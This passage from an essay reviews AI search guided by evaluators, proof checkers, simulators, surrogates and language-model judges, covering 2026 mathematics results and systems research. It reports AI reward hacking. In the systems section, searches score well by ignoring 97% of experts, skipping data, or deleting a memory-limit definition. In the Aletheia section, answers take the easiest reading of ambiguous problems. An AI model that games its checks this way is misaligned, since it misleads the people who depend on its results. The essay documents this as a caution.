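At least one system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, runs an evolutionary search over proofs anyway. It rewrites marked regions of Lean files, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs. According to *h1* (2026), some of these regions hold the proof, while others let the system fill in part of the statement, including whether a conjecture is true or false. AlphaProof Nexus has settled nine Erdős problems, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. This work and the 67-problem study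 are the evidence from mathematics that bears directly on evaluator-guided search.

In most of the best-known results of 2026, a model reasoned its way to an argument, often with a person, and the computer check came afterwards rather than guiding the search. In January, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument for Erdős problem 728, and a second system, Aristotle, turned it into a Lean proof, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts. Later in the year, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens and formalised the arguments afterwards, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

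In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Checking the solution took another 17 hours, as Welingelichte Kringen's *AI kraakt 372 wiskundeproblemen* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 more problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* describes one model that tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and averaged three hours of computing per solution.

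Alpöge describes combining two ideas for the Riemann hypothesis in a simplified setting and steering Claude, Anthropic's model, to the corresponding point in the real problem. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His account includes nothing like a database of scored candidates used to generate the next proposals.

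Exact checking still mattered for these results. Without Lean, nobody could have certified a 17-million-line proof in a day. Checkable problems probably also helped to train the models, for the reasons Wei gives. But it is unclear whether the ability to reason through a proof extends to work that cannot be checked this way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

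*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classed most of the results in OpenAI's October release as general proofs and counted counterexamples for only 78 of the release's 372 problems, about a fifth. Finding a counterexample is closer to evaluator-guided search than proving a general result, because a counterexample is a construction that a program can often check quickly. The well-known 2026 disproofs of the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra were both counterexamples.

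That is a share of successes, so it doesn't give the success rate on each kind of problem. Some of the other results, such as faster algorithms, are also constructions. Even so, the claim about counterexamples doesn't hold for this release, which makes its results more impressive as mathematics but less useful as evidence for the search loop.

### What the conversion costs

Soon after AlphaEvolve's launch, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) asked in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* how much human work went into its results. He noted that users can adjust many settings and that finding good ones may take a lot of experience and experiment. Google DeepMind had not published the hours people spent, the number of attempts or the computing used. It had also named only the 13 problems where AlphaEvolve beat the record, and left out more than 37 where it didn't.

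Georgiev and colleagues answered part of this a few months later. They set out to report every problem they had tried, including failures and brief attempts, and said preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. On one easy problem, a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model beat the published record. But the team included Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, and had chosen problems that mostly already asked for a best possible number. They also found that AlphaEvolve always did better when an expert on the problem used it, and that their own prompts improved with practice. A few hours is therefore a low estimate for anyone whose problem doesn't already ask for such a number. The many months that experts spent finding workable scores for AlphaEvolve are probably a better guide.

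Proofs require a different kind of work, which is making sure that the formal statement matches what people meant. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that did not match. At least 83% of the mistakes arose in translation into Lean, and some of the rest were already in the original question. Erdős problem 978, for instance, is about whether a certain kind of formula produces infinitely many values that are not divisible by a given power of any prime. The original wording included formulas whose every value is divisible by such a power, for which the answer is trivially no. People discovered this when they tried to write the problem in Lean, and the question now has extra conditions.

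If a problem is stated wrongly, even an exact evaluator will check solutions to a different problem. Left to Solve, a website that sends volunteers' AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* points out that the site's own records include valid proofs of wrongly stated questions. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the problems came with complete Lean proofs, but when Leech and colleagues wrote four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

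Mathematicians can find such mistakes with little effort. The *Formal Conjectures* team regularly runs automatic provers on its open problems, and when a prover settles one, a person looks at the result. Usually the prover succeeded because of an error in the statement, which the team then fixes. The same collection later provided OpenAI with a statement of the Navier–Stokes problem that had been written before anyone had a solution to fit it to.

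### Solved and understood

On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration against the way AI companies use open problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that mathematicians want understanding, for which a solution is only a proxy, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas. More than 8,000 mathematicians have since signed, according to Welingelichte Kringen. Lean is an exact evaluator of whether a theorem is true, but if the medallists are right, it is only a proxy evaluator of mathematical progress.

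There is evidence that the proxy can miss something important. In November, OpenAI published a long paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices. One intermediate step was a result about circuit size, in an area where there had been little progress since the early 1970s. OpenAI didn't announce this result. Fakti.bg's *Модел на OpenAI реши 50-годишен проблем по информатика* reports that two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed it while reading the paper. Nobody had asked for the result, so there was no reason for the search to flag it.

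But solutions can also lead to understanding. A week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects more of this, arguing in *The Mathocalypse* that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's October results, they could do all sorts of new things with them. The medallists' objection therefore doesn't make the solutions worthless, but it does mean that the number of solved problems can rise much faster than the understanding mathematicians care about, which nobody has a way to score.

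### Whether other fields can follow

Mathematical problems could be given a score mainly because people can write down the rules that determine whether a proof is valid, and can apply them without measuring anything in the world. Mathematicians also had a large library of vetted definitions and long lists of clearly posed questions. Many of those questions took human effort to make clear. For example, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who curates the Erdős problems, often had to work out the most sensible version of an ambiguous question (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

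Theoretical computer science has the same advantages, and AI has solved major problems there too. Ordinary software has some of them. A program can prove that code meets a written specification, but people still have to write a specification that covers what they want. In laboratory science, a computer can check a calculation about a molecule without error, and the result can still fail to match the real molecule. So turning a laboratory problem into one with a score has to end in an experiment. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that "wet labs don't lie".

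An alignment researcher could define honesty formally and prove that a system satisfies the definition, but there is no vetted library of such definitions. A bad definition might also survive for a long time, because a proof that a system meets it would look like success. In mathematics, an unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to recheck the statement. Alignment researchers would need an equally easy way to find out that they had scored the wrong thing.

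## Searching when each real test is slow or expensive

If it takes four days to cycle a battery cell or four hours to benchmark a database, nobody can score thousands of proposals one after another. But researchers can often run tens or hundreds of real tests, meaning the most faithful measurements available to them. They can spend every test on a new proposal, use quicker tests to reject weak proposals early, replace the real system with a simulator, or fit a surrogate model to the results they already have. Most serious attempts combine these approaches.

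Testing every proposal works better than it used to. FunSearch drew about a million proposals and AlphaEvolve needs thousands, but in *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three similar open-source systems only 100 iterations on each of ten computing problems, such as scheduling jobs and moving data between clouds. One of the three, OpenEvolve, makes one proposal per iteration and runs the full evaluation on it. Averaged over three runs with GPT-5, it beat the human-designed reference on six problems, tied on one and fell short on three. A search took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30. Most of these evaluations were simulations, but getting these results with so few of them is encouraging for anyone with a slower test. Someone who can run 100 real tests should probably try this first, or at least run it as a comparison, because every substitute for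 the real test introduces its own errors.

### Discarding weak candidates early

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends checking first that a program runs safely, then that its answers are correct, and only then how well it performs. Performance tests can also be done in stages. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with a rough cost model, then using simulators of increasing detail, then emulators, which run real software on an imitation of the hardware or network, and finally the real system.

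Staging rejects candidates that do badly in an early test, on the assumption that they would also have done badly in the final one. This is safe when a program crashes, but it is a guess when the program runs and scores poorly, and noise in the scores makes the guess less reliable. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 5%, and a change makes a program 2% better. If the new program must outscore its parent in the early stage, with one run of each, this improvement will be rejected about 39% of the time. A change that makes the program 2% worse will pass equally often.

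One of the three open-source systems, GEPA, has a filter like this. It runs the full evaluation only on proposals that first do better on a small sample of test cases. On a network congestion problem, where random start times made the scores vary, GEPA rejected 89–97% of proposals. Many of those were surely bad, but with GPT-5, all three GEPA runs finished at exactly the human design's score of 68.97, while OpenEvolve, which has no such filter, averaged 92.24. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each proposal several times and taking the median, which uses up some of the time the filter is meant to save.

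A filter can also let a bad candidate through or reject a good one, and the second mistake can be much worse. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) needed roughly four hours to benchmark one candidate design for a data-storage system, so 100 candidates would take almost 17 days. Letting a bad candidate through wastes four hours, but rejecting a good one may lose the best result of the search, and nobody finds out because that candidate is never benchmarked. They propose having a language model read each candidate's code and decide whether to benchmark it, but they have not tested the idea and leave open how strict the filter should be. Anyone who uses a filter can estimate what it is losing by running the full test on a few rejected candidates.

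### Simulators and the case from computer systems

Simulators have their best claim in research on computer systems, the field that designs networks, databases and operating systems. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that evaluator-guided search suits this field unusually well because performance problems come with reliable evaluators. By their count, more than a third of the papers at the field's top venues have a performance-improving algorithm as their main contribution. Their reasons are these:

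- Running a system on representative work shows directly whether a change made it faster or cheaper.
- Correctness is usually easy to check. A program can confirm that a load balancer assigned every task, or that a router forwarded every packet.
- The code that needs improving is often short, so people can read and understand what the search found.
- Researchers already build simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system.

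Their best example concerns AI models made of many sub-networks, called experts, that run on different processors. Some experts get much more work than others, so a balancing program copies the busy ones and decides where each copy goes. An open-source version of this program took 540 milliseconds, and a private version from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve found a version that took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The balance was measured in a simulator of only 168 lines, but the running time was measured directly, so the gain in speed doesn't depend on the simulator being right.

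Other results depend heavily on the simulator's accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also searched for better ways to order database transactions, using a simulator in which every operation takes one unit of time. In a real database some operations take far longer than others, so a schedule that is much shorter in the simulator could be only slightly shorter in practice, or even longer.

Using a simulator means assuming that whatever it leaves out doesn't matter. Cheng and colleagues point out that how much detail is enough depends on the solutions that the search might explore as well as on the system. Engineers may have found over years of use that a simulator predicts the performance of their designs well, but they only tried designs that made sense to them. A search can find a strange design that works in the simulator only because the simulator leaves something out. Test conditions matter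 too. When the team evolved rules for renting cheap cloud machines that can disappear at short notice, and tested them on a single pattern of availability, the rules did worse on other patterns.

The searches also found loopholes. One balancing program got an excellent score by giving no weight to 97% of the experts. A data-transfer program cut its costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. In another search, the model deleted the definition of a memory limit and had the program continue after the resulting error. A computer can check for all of these, and the team fixed the balancing problem by requiring at least one copy of every expert. So the claim that correctness is easy to check mostly holds, provided someone has thought of the rule to check.

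Evaluator-guided search fares worse when many operations happen at once. Zheng and colleagues gave a search a $50 budget to build a fast data store and got one that lost updates, meaning that a user's change could silently vanish. Another design was fast and scaled well, but people who inspected the code found a data race, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations interleave in certain orders. There are far too many possible orders to test them all. Zheng and colleagues propose a machine-checked proof that the program is correct under every order, which would make correctness an exact score and leave the benchmark to measure only speed.

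Cheng and colleagues exclude problems whose solutions are hard to compare or slow to evaluate. One of their attempts, on compressing an AI model's weights, took 12 hours and produced a model that predicted text worse than the one the existing method produced. Their argument covers a good deal of systems research, but it relies on quick tests, so it offers limited help to someone whose simulator takes a day to run.

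A search can also test candidates on a smaller version of the real system. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) is about whether people who want a good prompt for an expensive language model can search for it using a cheaper one. This works only if the prompts that work best on the cheaper model also work well on the expensive one.

### Why a search leads a surrogate astray

When a simulator is too slow, or nobody knows enough to write one, people can fit a surrogate model to past measurements. It can usually score a candidate in a fraction of a second. Its predictions depend on new candidates being similar enough to the measured ones for the same pattern to hold, but a search tends to produce candidates that are too different.

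An enzyme's activity might rise steadily between 20 and 40 °C and collapse above 50. A straight line would fit measurements from the lower range almost perfectly. It would also predict more activity at 60 °C and still more at 80. Someone who tested only temperatures between 20 and 40 °C would think the line was excellent, but a search using it would choose 80 °C, because the prediction is highest there.

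Real surrogates have many inputs and more flexible shapes, but the same thing happens. Measurements keep the surrogate's errors small near the data, but nothing limits them further away, so it overestimates some candidates there and underestimates others. The search keeps the candidates with the highest predictions, so it collects the overestimated ones. These become the parents of the next round, and their offspring can lie even further from the data.

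In a search over variants of the green fluorescent protein, for example, Liu and colleagues trained their surrogate on variants near the natural sequence and then froze it. The surrogate's score rose while the measured fluorescence fell, so the score alone would have made the search look successful. Because the surrogate was frozen, nothing corrected this error.

A small budget limits how much refitting the surrogate to new measurements can help, because there are few of them and the search determines where they are taken, so they cover the space unevenly. Many physical systems also change abruptly. For example, a network loses almost no data until traffic exceeds its capacity, and then it loses a lot. A standard surrogate has to learn that jump from the measurements alone.

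Liu and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply the missing knowledge. They fitted several surrogates to the same 12 simulations of a network in which many computers send data at once, then used each surrogate to predict the number of senders at which losses would begin. On eight new network settings, the best standard surrogate was off by an average of 2.1 steps on the scale of sender counts tested. A formula written by a language model and fitted to the same 12 simulations was off by 0.5. The test was small and covered a textbook phenomenon that was surely in the model's training data, so it provides little evidence about problems where the science is unknown.

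*Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) divides the work in a similar way to predict a neural network's accuracy without training it. A language model writes formulas that combine four quick measurements of an untrained network. A standard optimiser then fits each formula to networks of known accuracy. To guard against formulas that merely memorise the data, the method uses a separate fifth of those networks to choose which formulas to keep. But Lai and colleagues keep the winning formula fixed, and they note that earlier predictors that worked on one family of networks could mislead on another. Checking a formula on networks from the same pool can't reveal that problem, so people would need fresh measurements whenever they moved a search to a new family.

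### How Janus rations real tests

Liu and colleagues built Janus so that the predictors could change as the search moved, and so that a wrong prediction could do only limited damage. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes new candidate programs by editing earlier ones that have already passed a real test. In a battery task, for instance, a candidate is a program that returns a charging schedule.
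2. The model also writes small programs that predict a candidate's score. They can include equations, or separate rules for separate conditions, such as a congested and an uncongested network.
3. Janus fits the adjustable numbers in each predictor to an archive of real outcomes. The archive keeps the best candidates, recent ones, and ones close to the border between valid and invalid.
4. Janus ranks the predictors by how well they pick winners, using the formula quality = λ₁(1 − R) + λ₂N + λ₃ρ. R measures how far the best of a predictor's top few picks falls short of the true best in the archive. N measures how well the order of its top picks matches the true order, and ρ measures agreement across the whole archive. The λs are weights, and most of the weight is on R and N, since confusing the 40th-best candidate with the 60th does no harm.
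5. Janus groups similar candidates together and, for each group, uses the predictors with the best record there. After n of a predictor's recommendations in a group have had real tests, that record has a weight of n/(n + κ), and the quality score from the archive has the rest. When n equals the constant κ, the two count equally.
6. Janus gives real tests to the candidates with the highest priority, where priority = w₁ps + w₂pu + w₃d. Here p is the predicted chance that the candidate is valid, s its predicted score, u the uncertainty of that prediction, and d how different the candidate is from earlier ones. The ws are weights.
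7. Janus runs the real test and discards the prediction. Only a candidate with a valid real result can become a parent, but every result, good or bad, goes into the archive.

Janus also sends an unranked candidate to the real test now and then, in case all the predictors underrate something good.

The rule that parents must have real test results matters most. In the protein example, the search built one unmeasured variant on another until it was far from any data. In Janus, every candidate is a single edit away from a program with a real result. A bad predictor can still waste tests or delay a good candidate, but the search can't follow its predictions through a long series of untested programs.

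### What Janus saved

Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a matched baseline, which had the same starting program and the same budget of real tests but no predictors. They ran both three times on each of five tasks and counted how many real tests each needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement:

| Task | Baseline | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge a battery quickly without wearing it out | 82 | 32 | 61% |
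| Manage the queue at a network bottleneck | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Shape a device that separates two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Run a chemical reactor without overheating it | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restock shops with perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

On average, Janus needed 59.1% fewer real tests than the baseline. The two largest reductions come from tasks where the baseline needed fewer than 30 tests, and with three runs each, a difference of a few tests could be luck. The battery and network results are more persuasive and suggest that Janus can cut the number of real tests roughly in half. Janus also beat the best human-designed reference on all five tasks, while the baseline fell short of it on the light and reactor tasks.

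To do this, Janus uses 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real test as the baseline. That is still at most about 26,000 tokens, which is trivial if a test takes days.

Liu and colleagues also tried a standard statistical model, a Gaussian process, as the surrogate, which predicted each program's score from the scores of programs with similar code. It did much worse, falling below the baseline with no surrogate on four of the five tasks. Programs with similar code can behave very differently, so the problem may have been the choice of inputs rather than surrogates in general. Still, the result is a good reason to run the search without a surrogate as a comparison. The quality of the language model matters too. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash on the battery task, Janus was behind the baseline on average over the budget, though it finished ahead.

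All the "real" tests in these experiments were simulations. For the battery task, the evaluator simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and passed the results to a formula that predicts a battery's lifetime from its early wear. So Janus's ground truth was itself a surrogate applied to simulated data. If an error in the simulator or the formula had given a charging schedule an undeservedly high score, Janus would have accepted that schedule as a parent.

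Simulations are also more consistent than experiments. In the network and restocking tasks, the team fixed the random conditions in advance, so every candidate faced the same ones. Two physical battery cells on the same schedule will age differently, so a lucky result could put a poor program among the parents and give undeserved credit to the predictors that recommended it. The results are good evidence that Janus saves calls to a slow but repeatable evaluator. Testing whether it saves as many physical experiments would require running it with a real laboratory, perhaps a robotic one.

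### Which of AlphaEvolve's results reached use

People can search on a stand-in and still measure the true target once at the end, as Google did with its scheduling rule. Google DeepMind's review of AlphaEvolve's first year gives some idea of how often this happens. Outside mathematics, it reports a figure or a concrete outcome for 13 applications. It doesn't state how AlphaEvolve scored the candidates, so the grouping below is an inference from what each result measures:

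| Probable score | Applications |
|---|---|
| Held-out data or test cases | DNA sequencing, power grids, natural-disaster risk, advertising campaigns |
| Simulation or calculation | Chip circuit, computer caches, quantum circuits, delivery routes |
| Direct measurement of software | Database writes, size of compiled software, and three speed-ups, at the payments company Klarna, the chip company Substrate and the chemistry-software company Schrödinger |

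By this count, eight of the 13 were probably scored with stand-ins for the real test, though one or two could belong in another row. For example, the 20% cut in database writes could have been measured by replaying old workloads instead of watching live ones.

When software's performance can be measured directly, the score is closer to the actual goal. Klarna wanted to train a large model faster, and the model now trains twice as fast and is also better. Schrödinger's software for simulating molecules runs about four times as fast. The company hopes that this will shorten drug development, but measuring the software's speed can't show whether it will.

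Of the eight that probably used stand-ins, three have clear evidence of working in practice. Google built the circuit into its next generation of AI chips. The quantum circuits ran on Willow, Google's quantum processor, and made molecular simulations possible there. A senior director at PacBio, which makes DNA sequencers, said that AlphaEvolve's solution makes its instruments meaningfully more accurate. The delivery routes may be a fourth, since they save the logistics company FM Logistic more than 15,000 kilometres a year, but that figure may have been calculated from planned routes.

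Google's engineers trusted the circuit enough to put it into a chip, but the first-year review doesn't report how much it saves. The scheduling rule is still the best-documented case, because Google DeepMind (2025) reported how much it saved in live use. The review lists only successes, so readers can't tell from it how often designs that scored best on a stand-in failed the real test.

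## Using a language model as the evaluator

A language model can read a research idea or a proof written in ordinary prose, which no simulator can score, and give an opinion that a search can use as a score. This would extend evaluator-guided search to almost anything that people can describe. But the opinion is a proxy for the true target, and often nobody has measured how good a proxy it is. The best evidence comes from a few cases where people later compared a model's opinion with a more reliable measure.

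### How MADE turns a request into a score

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built a search with no computed score at all. They expected a single overall mark to be unstable, because a question such as whether a chart is good can mean many things. Their system, MADE, divides the question into smaller ones:

1. A language model splits the user's request into k requirements that a solution either meets or doesn't. For a chart, one might be that it has a title.
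2. A second model, the creator, writes four candidate solutions. MADE runs each one and discards any that fail to run.
3. A third model, the judge, looks at what each candidate produced, such as the finished chart. It marks every requirement 1 or 0 and writes down what is wrong.
4. The score is the fraction of requirements met, (v₁ + … + vₖ)/k, where each v is one of the marks.
5. MADE copies the best candidates unchanged into the next round and uses the top half as parents. The creator revises the parents in response to the judge's criticism.

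The search runs for up to three rounds. The creator was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, and the judge was the stronger GPT-4o. On a test of chart drawing, MADE averaged 59.85 out of 100 with the judge's written criticism and 54.30 when the creator received only the score. A single attempt by a model without search averaged 46.20. Most computed scores don't show what to fix, so written criticism is an advantage of language-model judges.

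MADE's main result is on DevAI, a set of 55 AI-programming tasks with 365 requirements in total. It met 61.9% of the requirements, while GPT-Pilot, the best of three rival systems, met 39.9%. MADE's first-round candidates already met 48.5%, so the search added only about 13 points of the 22-point gap.

### Who graded the results

MADE improved on all four of its benchmarks, but on two of them, the chart test and BigGen, the judge that guided the search also did the final grading. BigGen tests skills such as planning and reasoning, and the average score there rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. Selecting for a judge's approval will normally raise that judge's scores, so these gains show little more than that the loop runs properly. Zhao and colleagues name no independent grader for the other two benchmarks, DevAI and InfoBench (a test of following complicated instructions).

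The figures for the rival systems on DevAI come from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which introduced the tasks. Its team had an AI judge mark the three systems' programs, and also had three human experts mark them and argue until they agreed. MADE's comparison uses the AI judge's marks:

| System | Requirements met, AI judge | Requirements met, human experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 39.9% | 29.0% |
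| OpenHands | 26.5% | 28.7% |
| MetaGPT | 5.7% | 6.6% |

The judge's scores were close to the experts' for two systems but 11 points too high for GPT-Pilot. The experts rated GPT-Pilot and OpenHands almost equally, so a search using this judge would have favoured programs like GPT-Pilot's without good reason. This error is systematic, and nobody knows whether MADE's 61.9% contains one of similar size.

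Before discussing their verdicts, pairs of human experts disagreed on roughly 10–30% of requirements. The AI judge matched the experts' final verdict on 84–90% of requirements, about as often as their own initial verdicts did, and cost $31 instead of about $1,300. It could open and search a project's files. A simpler judge without those tools matched the experts on only 60% of requirements when assessing OpenHands's work. Even with a clear list of requirements, a judge therefore needs to be able to inspect the work properly.

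Zhao and colleagues tested whether their judge was consistent by making its output more random and having it score the same charts repeatedly. The correlation between repeats was about 0.9, which suggests that the scores contain little random noise, but this test can't detect systematic error.

One result on DevAI is also hard to explain if the judge was accurate. The best first-round candidates fully solved two of the 55 tasks, while the final candidates solved one. A difference of one task could be chance, but MADE carries its best candidates forward, so it shouldn't lose a finished solution. If both figures come from the same run, the judge must have given that solution less than a full score and ranked a worse one above it.

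MADE's search was also very short. With four candidates and three rounds, it tried at most 16 candidates per task, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. A search this short mostly repairs omissions that the judge has just pointed out, and gaming the judge usually takes longer to appear. MADE costs about 28 cents per task, so a run 100 times as long would cost around $28 per task. Human graders could then compare early and late winners to see whether the judge's marks had diverged from theirs.

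### Tournament winners in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, searches for scientific hypotheses. It replaces absolute marks with a tournament. A ranking agent, based on Google's Gemini model, compares hypotheses by simulating a scientific debate about them, and each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, as chess players do. In the standard Elo system, a hypothesis rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

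1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Other agents study what wins and loses, then revise the hypotheses.

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's later hypotheses were rated higher than its earlier ones. On 15 biomedical goals, its hypotheses also came to be rated higher than the best guesses of the experts who had set the problems. Both findings rest on ratings from the system's own ranking agent. Those ratings could rise because the newer hypotheses are better science or because they are better at winning simulated debates.

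The firmer evidence comes from people and experiments. Experts who didn't know which system had written which hypothesis rated Co-Scientist's highest for novelty and impact on 11 problems. Laboratory work followed on three topics:

- For acute myeloid leukaemia, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs and combinations of drugs. Experts selected from its suggestions, and some of the treatments killed cancer cells in laboratory tests at realistic doses.
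- For liver fibrosis, it proposed new targets for treatment, and acting on them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.
- It also proposed how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its answer matched an experimental finding that the researchers had not yet published.

These results are much better evidence than the ratings, and they show that the whole process can produce hypotheses worth testing. But scientists worked with the system on all three topics, so the results don't show how much the tournament contributed. To measure that, researchers would also need to test some low-ranked hypotheses and see whether they failed more often.

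### Ideas that lost their lead

Testing a few winners in the laboratory can't show how often a judge is wrong. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came closer to measuring this by having researchers carry out 43 ideas about language models, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers were assigned ideas at random within topics they had chosen, and spent an average of 103 hours on each. Other experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

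An automated ranking had already shaped the AI ideas. The system, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to rank the rest, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Human experts then scored the ideas on paper, before anyone had tried them. The average scores, out of 10, changed as follows:

| Quality | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
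|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the other ideas on every measure before execution, but lower on all of them afterward. With only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell more, and that difference is statistically significant. On most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterward. Among the AI ideas, those rated most exciting before execution tended to be rated somewhat less exciting than the rest afterward.

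Selection may be part of the explanation, as with the surrogates. The tournament had picked the AI ideas from a large pool for how promising they sounded, while the human ideas had been filtered less heavily. Si and colleagues also found that reviewers considered more factors once they had results to examine, and noticed weaknesses they had overlooked in the written ideas.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and current ones probably generate better ideas. The finding about reviewers doesn't depend on the model in the same way, because the reviewers were human experts, and their opinions of untested ideas still poorly predicted how those ideas would turn out. A language-model judge that imitated them perfectly would predict just as poorly. Current models are also not close to imitating expert reviewers, as Baig and colleagues found with AI safety proposals.

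Some AI systems now write entire research papers, which a model can also review. Reviewing a paper is a better test than reviewing an idea because a paper contains results. But *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and give novelty less attention than expert reviewers do. A search that used such reviews as its score would tend to produce sound papers with little new in them. A reviewer who sees only the paper also has to trust its reported results, whereas the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues had the code too.

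### What Aletheia's checker let through

Mathematics allows a stricter test of a judge, because experts can usually settle whether a proof is right. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research system that works in ordinary mathematical prose, without Lean. Aletheia has three parts, all based on Gemini. One writes a solution, one checks it and one revises it, until the checker approves or the attempt reaches a limit. Separating the checking from the writing helps the model find flaws it missed while writing. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

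In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open, the sweep behind the 6.5% figure that *LeanMarathon* cites. The percentage refers to the answers that people could grade, not to the 700 problems:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the checker approved | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
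| Answers to the question that Erdős meant | 13 |

By the team's later count, nine of the 13 already had solutions in the literature and only four were new, two of which solved just part of a problem. An earlier report by Feng and colleagues, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), had counted five new ones.

The checker approved 137 answers with fundamental flaws, partly because Aletheia could solve so few of the problems. If the checker overlooked no correct answers, and we leave out the 12 ambiguous ones, it approved a wrong answer on 137 of the 625 problems Aletheia failed to solve, or 22%. A checker that rejects the other 78% can still approve about two wrong answers for every right one if failures outnumber successes ten to one.

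The other 50 mistakes were valid proofs that didn't answer the intended question. Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer, even when an expert would immediately see that the question means something else. Feng and colleagues compare this to gaming a score. The checker presumably tended to accept the same interpretation because it used the same underlying model.

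Newer versions of Aletheia do better. In February 2026, two of them attempted First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Both versions answered the same six problems and declined the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that experts judged four of one version's answers correct and five of the other's. The base models had improved, but every problem in this set also had a known solution, so there were many more correct answers for the checker to approve.

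The third First Proof set, in October 2026, had similar problems and expert referees. A system called ProofCouncil got nine of ten right, and GPT-6 Astra got seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three of the other five right.

Better proposers make a judge's approval more trustworthy even if the judge hasn't improved, because fewer wrong answers reach it. But success is still rare on hard open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 open problems chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A judge that approved wrong answers to 5% of the others would have accepted about three false solutions, more than the number of correct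 ones. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this by requiring a proof in Lean.

### A longer search guided only by judges

The best recent test of a judge inside a long search was at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system entered, which used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron model. It first wrote 384 proofs per problem, and two of the versions each judged every proof eight times. If no proof received full marks in all 16 judgments, the system used the judges' criticism to revise the best ones, producing 192 new proofs in each later round. With a limit of eight rounds in total, it could write up to 1,728 proofs per problem, more than 100 times the number of MADE's candidates.

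Official graders gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own judges had estimated about 32. They were right about the four fully solved problems, and the whole excess came from the other two, which the graders gave one point each. After the contest, a jury of three models from other companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) marked the proofs and also arrived at about 32. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the similar overestimates to a shared blind spot.

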